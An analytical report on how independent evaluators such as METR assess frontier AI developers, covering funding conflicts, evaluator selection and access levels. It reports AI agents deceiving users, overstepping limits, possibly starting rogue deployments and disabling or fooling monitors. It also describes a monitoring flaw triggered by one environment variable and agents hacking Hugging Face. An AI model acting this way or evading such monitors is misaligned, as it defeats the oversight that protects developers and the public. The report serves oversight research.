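METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text developers use to measure and bill the use of their models). Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

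Refusing developers' money removes one important conflict of interest but does not make an evaluator neutral. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of METR's funders also support other work on catastrophic risk and might be more interested in alarming findings than in reassuring ones.

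OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment can be in cash or in credit toward use of its models, some assessors decline it, and it never depends on the results. The company argues that the field needs stable funding. This concern is reasonable, since Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to sustain enough assessors.

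Some evaluators also have a business interest in the companies they examine. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and likens its role to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation more than an independent check.

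### Anthropic's appointment of Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will have the leading role and will test models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

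Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it said in announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It defended direct payment as a temporary measure, citing the importance and urgency of the work. Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, and was discussing pilots in which METR and others would use their own money (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*).

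The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's staff on its Claude models. Andersen sold consulting to Enron, the company it audited, whereas Accenture earns money by helping other businesses use Claude, so it could put off its own customers if its evaluators found Claude unsafe. This conflict of interest remains even though Accenture may earn only a small part of its income from Claude and has a reason to be accurate, since those customers would blame it for missing a serious fault.

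On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP, which names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among them, quotes three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with those companies.
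- The evaluator should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares the second condition with Accenture's existing partnership. On a plain reading, the appointment fails that condition, because the partnership includes a joint business group and a training programme for 30,000 people, which are hard to call insignificant.

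A developer can satisfy the third condition by paying a flat fee, since the letter's minimum terms do not rule out payment by the developer. But if the developer also decides whether to renew the contract, a critical report could still cost the evaluator future income. The same incentive existed in Gujarat, where a factory could reward leniency without writing a favourable result into the contract, because it could hire a different auditor the next year.

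### Who chooses the evaluator

Complaints about developers choosing their own evaluators predate the embedded programmes. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports that in March 2024 signatories of an open letter asked companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications for access, partly to stop companies from selecting who evaluated them.

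Two and a half years later, Anthropic and OpenAI still chose their own assessors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under many of the November agreements OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a conflict of interest.

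Developers can legitimately want a say in who evaluates them, because an embedded evaluator may see trade secrets worth billions of dollars and they need to trust that person to protect them. A right to reject someone on security grounds, with a written reason that a neutral body can review, would meet that need. A general right to approve team members goes further, because it lets a company keep out a critic without saying why.

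Security measures can also make an evaluator more dependent on one company. According to Reuters, one proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks to competitors, but it could also leave a small evaluator with a single client, whose departure would be a financial disaster. Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

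### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals address different parts of the problem, so some of them would work best in combination.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on developers | A developer can stop paying after a critical report | Who chooses the evaluator |
| Pooled fund that selects and pays evaluators | An evaluator depends on one client | Influence of the companies that finance the fund |
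| Assignment by a third party | A developer can shop for leniency | The developer may refuse entry or restrict the work |
| Repeat measurement by a second outsider | Careless or biased work goes unnoticed | Both outsiders need access |
| Public inspectors | Private evaluators depend on clients or donors | Political pressure and limited expertise |

Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for pooled funding. Each large developer would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set standards for assessors, and choose and pay them. The plan also includes regular rotation of assessors, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

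Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. This would be quick, but the Forum represents the developers that the assessors would examine. A voluntary fund with five equal contributors would also lose a fifth of its income if one left after an unfavourable report, and its managers would know this when they chose the next assessor. A levy set by law would remove the threat of withdrawal, but a developer could still influence the managers in other ways, so the rules for appointing them would matter as much as the source of the money.

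Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone is a weak remedy, because the old system already limited a firm to three years at a plant. Assigning evaluators by lottery addresses the problem more directly, but it is harder to arrange for AI. In the first year of the experiment, the researchers had 42 audit firms to choose from, all certified to do the same job. CNBC describes the field of AI evaluators as a handful of small groups, and they have different specialities. A neutral body could match evaluators to assignments by skill and use a lottery only where several are qualified.

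Repeat measurement has attracted less attention, although it was central to the experiment. A second evaluator could repeat one in five of the first one's tests, chosen at random after the first has submitted its results. This would be easier in one respect than rechecking factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model and its activity logs. Tying evaluators' pay to how closely their results agree would be riskier, because two evaluators who expect to be compared may settle on the same conventional method and share its errors. Such pay is better suited to quantities that a second evaluator can observe directly, such as the share of planted sabotage that monitoring catches, than to estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

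Public inspectors could have a legal right of entry and no need to win clients. But government employment does not guarantee good measurement. Gujarat introduced private auditors because public inspection seemed to be failing, and the NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the corrosion even though the plant's owner did not choose them or pay their salaries. A government can also cut an inspectorate's hours, as the NRC's recent reductions show.

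Another option is to create a regulated market of private verifiers. An article in Fortune (2026) supports a bill called the FRONTIER Act partly on the ground that it would create such a market and attract engineers and auditors to it. More evaluators would make rotation and lotteries easier. But Gujarat already had a market of private auditors, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. So a law that creates demand for verification also needs to settle who selects the verifier and how much the work should cost.

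None of these remedies fully addresses assessors' personal conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an assessor who used to work for a developer may still own its shares or hope for a job there later. Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before joining an assessed company would reduce this problem, but they would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

### Unpaid evaluators still need permission

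Evaluators who are paid by someone other than the developer still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR took no payment for any of them, but it carried out 12 in partnership with the developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

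A developer can use this need for permission to set the terms. According to Tom's Guide, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote that thezvi quotes, that its November agreement with METR covers less than METR had proposed. METR had no fee at stake in either case, but it could still have lost access.

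A developer can reward a lenient evaluator with continued access. An invitation to examine an unreleased model can bring publications, influence and donations, so in the inequality for Gujarat's auditors, the next invitation would count as part of the future business that an unpaid evaluator hopes to gain. A pooled fund could buy tokens at the normal price, so that evaluators did not need free ones, but it could not buy access to a model that the developer chose not to offer.

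METR's record is some evidence that evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill do not always stay silent. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic still gave it internal data for the assessment METR completed in October. This is encouraging, but it is one relationship during a period of intense public attention. It also provides no evidence about evaluators who were never invited, or about requests that an evaluator decided not to make.

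A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes a more favourable view of voluntary work. Responding to the charge that evaluators serve as public relations for AI companies, the commenter argues that groups with working methods make future regulation easier, because lawmakers would then mainly need to make cooperation compulsory. In Gujarat, audits were compulsory even before the reform, and a factory that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The White House accord is voluntary and carries no comparable penalty for an AI developer that turns an evaluator away.

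## What have outsiders measured at AI developers so far?

By November 2026, outside evaluators had tested unreleased models from four of the largest AI developers. They had also studied one company's internal data for eleven weeks and checked several of its own risk assessments. METR did most of this work and needed the developers' permission each time. Only part of it counts as independent measurement, because the rest relied on data or reasoning from the developers.

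### Four companies in one assessment

The broadest exercise was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and examines whether the AI agents that the companies used internally could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

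Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The raw text matters because a summary could leave out a passage where the model considers how to avoid detection. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which appeared in May.

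Risk assessments usually examine a single model at the time of its release. METR instead assessed the companies, using a process designed to be repeated periodically. A test at release would come too late to prevent harm from internal use of the model in the preceding weeks. Assessing a company also covers its safeguards, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

### Means, motive and opportunity

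METR organised its evidence much as a detective might. Means are the harmful actions that agents are able to take. Motive is whether they might attempt such actions, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so

P(rogue deployment) ≤ the smallest of P(means), P(motive) and P(opportunity).

METR did not assign numbers to these probabilities, but the inequality shows why the division is useful. If evaluators can establish that agents lack any one of the three, the risk is low regardless of the other two.

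**Means.** METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, lists the evidence on capabilities, some of it from four METR benchmarks and two others. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

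Agents did best on tasks where they could easily check their progress. An agent rebuilding a program, for example, can compare its version's output with the original's and correct its mistakes. METR found the same strength when agents looked for security flaws or made software run faster. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An agent trying to stay hidden would need those skills, and it would have no easy way to check whether anyone had noticed it.

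Using several kinds of test was a sensible precaution, because METR's later time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored. Information from the companies was consistent with the test results, since their agents were already doing significant engineering work.

**Motive.** METR collected incidents in which agents had misbehaved and rated each on two scales. "Overreach" describes how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it was not meant to have. "Deceptiveness" covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. The incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR also considered what the companies' training methods rewarded. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations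 of misbehaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's inclination to misbehave.

When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent whose only goal is to complete its task might still start extra copies of itself without permission if more computing power would help.

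A collection of incidents also cannot show how often agents misbehave, because it includes only what the companies notice and choose to share. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and detects 90 per cent of them, while another has 200 and detects 30 per cent. If both share everything they find, the first reports 90 incidents and the second 60, so the second looks safer even though its agents misbehaved twice as often.

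**Opportunity.** METR thought that companies could probably monitor their agents by reading the models' written reasoning. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing it down. Tests on four benchmarks measured how well models performed without written reasoning, and further experiments examined how misleading written reasoning could be.

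The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, since such training could make it less honest. Tests on the finished model cannot verify their statement, so an outsider would need the training records.

According to METR, the companies' real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them. METR's *Updates* record that three-week stress tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI each found new weaknesses.

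The evidence for the pilot therefore had mixed origins:

| Question | From tests and experiments | From the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges | How staff used agents, and trends in progress |
| Motive | Cheating in METR's own tasks | Incidents reported privately, and training methods |
| Opportunity | Performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and experiments on misleading reasoning | Model architecture, statements about training, and monitoring arrangements |

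METR could establish much of what it says about capabilities by testing the models itself. It relied far more on the companies for what it says about opportunity, because testing a model does not show how well its developer supervises it.

### How far a rogue deployment could have gone

METR concluded that AI developers' internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had everything required for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust. In METR's assessment, they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

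The reassuring half of this conclusion rests mainly on the agents' limited abilities. METR did not find that the agents lacked any motive to misbehave, or that monitoring would stop every attempt. Limited ability is a temporary protection, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

The conclusion also assumes that the company is actively investigating. An investigation starts only when somebody suspects a problem, and a small deployment might not raise suspicion. At Davis-Besse, evidence of corrosion was available for years, but nobody with the right knowledge investigated it. METR's wording does not specify how long a small deployment might run before anyone began to search.

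METR's conclusion also says "plausibly" without giving a probability. One reader might take the word to mean a 5 per cent chance and another 50 per cent, so the conclusion would be hard to compare with a second assessor's or with the one in METR's next report. The omission is understandable because there is no accepted method for calculating the probability, but METR could still have reported how its staff's individual estimates varied.

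None of the four companies could have made the judgement about all four alone, because they cannot test each other's unreleased models or read each other's incident reports. An outsider that all of them trust can tell whether a weakness is limited to one company or common across the industry. The pilot was partly independent, because METR chose its own tests and reached its own conclusions. But METR had no permanent presence at the companies, and the assessment was not unannounced, because the companies had to provide the models.

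### The concessions METR made

The pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluations for approval. Outside the pilot, METR still had to submit its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI for approval in June.

METR also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without publicity until it had approved non-public information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the remaining results would make the industry look better than it is.

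The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without a specific note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but did not ask for their approval.

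METR admits that it depends on the companies' cooperation, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing if the same rule applies to favourable claims. If METR left out only unflattering claims, the report became more flattering without containing anything false. METR does not say whether it did. The lack of comparisons is a loss for regulators and investors, who would want to know which company's monitoring worked worst.

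A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is a fair description of a voluntary system, since METR cannot do this work without access and no company has to offer it. But companies gain credibility from an outside assessment, so an evaluator has some bargaining power. METR used some of that power to keep control of the text. It also published a list of the concessions it made, which helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of what it published.

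### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

The pilot looked for one kind of danger at four companies. METR planned to repeat it in late 2026, but its next large exercise was narrower. METR lists an assessment for August to October 2026, which matches the dates of its work at Anthropic (12 August to 29 October). There, METR asked how fast models were improving, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

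About two and a half full-time staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the evidence they could see:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of computing power and of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- counts of lines of code, and spending on AI agents over time
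- internal surveys and about 15 interviews with important staff.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting and analyzing data and commenting on the results. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration. Their help must have saved weeks, but it also meant METR learned about the evidence partly through employees of the company it was assessing.

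The main estimate compares two rates of progress:

acceleration = (index points gained per year since October 2025) / (index points gained per year before then).

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9. In a hypothetical example, a company's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, which is also an acceleration of 1.9. If the earlier models had actually gained 13 points a year, the acceleration would fall to about 1.5 without any change in the recent data.

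METR gave reasons to think that the earlier rate might be too low. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, and Infobae reports that METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, a syndicated news report, notes that performance on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have improved as much.

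Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. Brinsa attributes this judgement to most of the staff who worked on the assessment, and NDTV mentions internal disagreements. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

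METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The estimate of 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress. It therefore measures something different from Anthropic's statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. On a simple reading of METR's guess, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would then be

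1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times the old rate,

and AI would be multiplying it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. This calculation is only as good as the guess behind it, and METR also said that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. The public can't choose between these figures, because Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence.

The staff surveys, in which employees claimed gains of about 12 times, are an especially poor guide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees had claimed half as much a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers who used AI tools in early 2026. They typically reported that the tools had increased the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR was sceptical even of that. The gap shows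 how much self-reported figures depend on who answers and what they are asked. It does not show that Anthropic's staff were wrong, because the surveys covered different people and different tools.

METR's long stay gave it information that it would have missed on a short visit. According to The Indian Express, the assessment covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October, after METR had started work, so an assessor who came for one day in August would have had no results for it.

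Even so, the assessment was not fully independent, because METR used Anthropic's data and index. It was not a surprise, because Anthropic had invited METR, and it did not involve a resident inspector, because the work had an end date. It was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September.

Anthropic could have calculated the 1.9 itself, since it had the scores of the unreleased models and had already published an estimate of 1.7 without them. But it could not provide an outsider's judgement on whether its public statements matched its private evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV.

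This deeper access came with less freedom to publish. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot, METR had seen less of each company, but it said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. A developer has more reason to demand redactions when an outsider has seen more of its secrets, though two exercises are too few to show that deeper access usually leads to more redaction.

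### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also carried out confirmatory reviews, in which it checks Anthropic's own assessment of its risks. METR lists five between October 2025 and November 2026. The first two covered sabotage, the possibility that a model might secretly work against the people using it. Two more covered the risks of automated research, and the fifth covered misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings.

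METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025 and agreed with its assessment of the risk. In the next such review, METR (2026) again agreed with the conclusion, this time that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It was less convinced by some of the report's reasoning.

The main disagreement was about how much misbehaviour Anthropic's tests would detect. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, which suggested that there could be more. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals that they cannot all see, and they use two separate searches to estimate how many both have missed:

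estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) / (found by both).

A second search can help estimate how many kinds of misbehaviour neither party has found. Suppose a developer finds 20 kinds and an outsider finds 10, of which five appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. Together the two searches found 25, so about 15 remain undiscovered. METR did not make this calculation, and it works only if the searches are independent. Two teams that use similar tests will find the same things and underestimate the total.

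METR's May 2026 review of the research section in Anthropic's next risk report was more critical. METR found weaknesses in the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

The size of the survey probably mattered more than the miscounted answer. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answered "no" to such a question, the share of all staff who would answer "yes" could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Losing one of those 20 answers would raise the limit only to about 15 per cent, while a survey of 200 employees who all answered "no" would lower it to 1.5 per cent.

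METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted that the risk was very low on the basis of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. A reviewer without other evidence might have had to choose between accepting a poor argument and rejecting a conclusion that was probably true.

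The sabotage review relied on outside evidence too. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such public use is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release one. It is also weak evidence of how a model behaves inside the company, where it may have access to code and computing power that customers don't have.

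Reviews can prompt corrections. For both of these reports, METR reviewed the original text and a revised version that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and advised readers to consult the review of the original. This preserves a public record of what the developer first got wrong, which readers would have had no reason to suspect if they had seen only the corrected version.

None of these exercises amounted to independent measurement on its own, and none was resident or unannounced. METR worked largely from a report Anthropic had written and other material Anthropic chose to share. A reviewer working this way can find a weak argument or a badly designed survey, but is much less likely to discover that a developer left out an unfavourable test, because the reviewer may not know the test took place.

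The latest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accompanied the eleven-week assessment. The extra access from that assessment let METR compare the public report with a private version and a large amount of internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

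These two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. But they show why the developer should not be the only one to interpret a threshold. A company that expects trouble or expense after crossing one has a reason to favour the interpretation that keeps it below. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

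In August 2026, METR also published an investigation, done in partnership with a developer, of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As with an unannounced inspection, the developer could not prepare the agents' behaviour for the assessor, because the incident happened before the investigation began. But this kind of investigation can cover only incidents that somebody has discovered.

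### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is the British government's own evaluator. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts models' success rates on cyber and autonomy tasks by release date. The cyber tasks have four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The autonomy tasks cover simplified AI research, simplified self-replication (in which a model copies itself onto other computers), and basic skills that a model would need before it could do anything more dangerous.

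These results are closer to independent measurement than METR's reviews, because they come from the institute's own tests rather than a developer's account of its tests. Working inside the developer and testing without notice matter less when outsiders measure the ability of a finished model. Advance notice doesn't let a developer alter a model it has already released, although it could replace the model with a new version. Outsiders are useful here because they can use the same tests on successive models. A developer might change its tests from one model to the next, and then nobody could tell how much of a rising score came from the model.

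Success rates measure what a model can do when a tester asks it to, but not how often it does something nobody asked for. A model could be excellent at copying itself and never try it unprompted, while a much weaker model might repeatedly use passwords without permission. To measure unrequested behavior, an evaluator has to give agents ordinary work, define in advance what they may do, and count the runs in which they exceed those limits.

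The number of runs limits what such a test can detect. Suppose that agents use a password without permission in three of every 100,000 sessions. The formula for random inspections gives an evaluator only a 3 per cent chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 runs. The evaluator would need about 100,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

Evaluators can reduce this number by creating situations that tempt the agent, for example by leaving a password in a file that it has to read. The rate in the test will then be much higher than in normal use. If misbehaviour happens only in such situations, the two rates are related by

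everyday rate = (share of sessions with such a temptation) × (rate of misbehaviour when tempted).

If an agent misuses the password in 20 per cent of tests that tempt it to, and meets a similar temptation in one in 1,000 ordinary sessions, it will misuse the password in one in 5,000 ordinary sessions. An outsider can measure the 20 per cent with its own tests, but it needs the developer's activity logs to find out how often the temptation arises.

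METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) already included plans to track unintended behaviour systematically over time and to measure how well automated monitoring works. METR's current proposal to developers focuses on evidence it can't generate alone. It wants to analyse companies' internal incidents, examine whether training may have hidden signs of worse misbehaviour, and assess whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

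## What access does an outside measurer need, and what do developers grant?

An outsider can test a finished model with little more than permission to use it, but needs access to the company itself to find out how the developer trains, monitors and uses that model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) lists what an embedded evaluator might use: infrastructure such as monitoring systems and unreleased models, conversations with staff, and documents such as activity logs and incident reports. Which of these the evaluator needs depends on the risk metric they have to produce.

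### Matching access to the metric

| Risk metric | What an outsider needs to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Length of tasks done without help | The most capable internal model, a version without safeguards, chains of thought, and enough time and computing power |
| Share of harmful actions that monitoring catches | The live monitoring system, permission to plant harmful actions, and records of how staff responded to alarms |
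| Rate of unauthorised actions | Complete usage logs, chains of thought, incident files, and records of what each agent had permission to do |
| Share of AI research led by AI | Project records, the instructions staff gave to agents, internal messages and interviews |

Measuring task length requires the least access to the company. Testers who have only the commercial product may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, so they need a version without safeguards. They also need to see the model's chains of thought to spot cheating and deliberate underperformance. Developers already grant much of this access. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had given cybersecurity and biosafety testers models with and without safeguards, and had let several other organisations read chains of thought.

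The catch rate is harder, because it depends on the whole system around the model:

catch rate = share of harmful actions that the monitor covers × share of those that it flags × share of the flags that staff handle properly.

If the monitor covers 90 per cent of harmful actions and flags 95 per cent of those, and staff deal properly with 90 per cent of the flags, the company catches about 77 per cent of harmful actions. An outside party that tests a copy of the monitor in its own office would measure only the 95 per cent.

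METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 shows why access to a developer's real system can matter. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read as they run) caused the system to misclassify the activity of internal agents, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A copy of the monitor built for outsiders might not have contained the flaw.

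For the rate of unauthorised actions, complete logs matter more than large ones. Suppose agents misuse passwords in 3 of every 100,000 sessions across 95 per cent of a company's activity, but in 300 of every 100,000 in an experimental project that accounts for the other 5 per cent. The true overall rate is

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 300 ≈ 18 per 100,000.

If an outsider's logs leave out the experimental project, it will report a rate of 3, a sixth of the true rate, however many sessions it reads. The outsider also needs to know what each agent had permission to do, since the same action can be routine in one project and a breach in another.

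Finding out why an incident happened requires more access than counting incidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR set out what a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

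METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had six days at OpenAI. They could not run the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. Even with full access, evaluators who have too little time may have to rely on tools they do not trust.

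Measuring the share of research led by AI requires almost no access to the model. Anthropic based its own index partly on Slack messages, and an outsider would need the same messages to check the index or produce a rival one. Interviews could establish who made a project's decisions when the written record is unclear. This metric also exposes the most about a company's plans, because project records show what it is working on next.

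### Proposed levels of access to a model

The EU's code of practice says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. These are unrelated to the similarly named automation levels in Anthropic's index.

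| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with chains of thought | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and see some internal states | Substantial, such as test methods and how well safety filters perform | A significant jump in ability |
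| AL3, "white-box" | See and alter all the model's internal states, and test its safety filters directly | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Under the code, appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels correspond to those three phrases, but this is their proposal, not an official reading.

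The advantage of grey-box access is easiest to see with rare behaviour. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a particular response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful response consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the model will produce it with probability

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001.

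An evaluator who can see these probabilities can get the answer from one calculation, while one who can only read responses would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A model can express the same harmful intention in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower limit on the probability of the intention. The method is also much harder to apply to an agent's long sequence of actions than to a short answer.

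The proposal also covers time. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version that outsiders test may differ from the one it releases.

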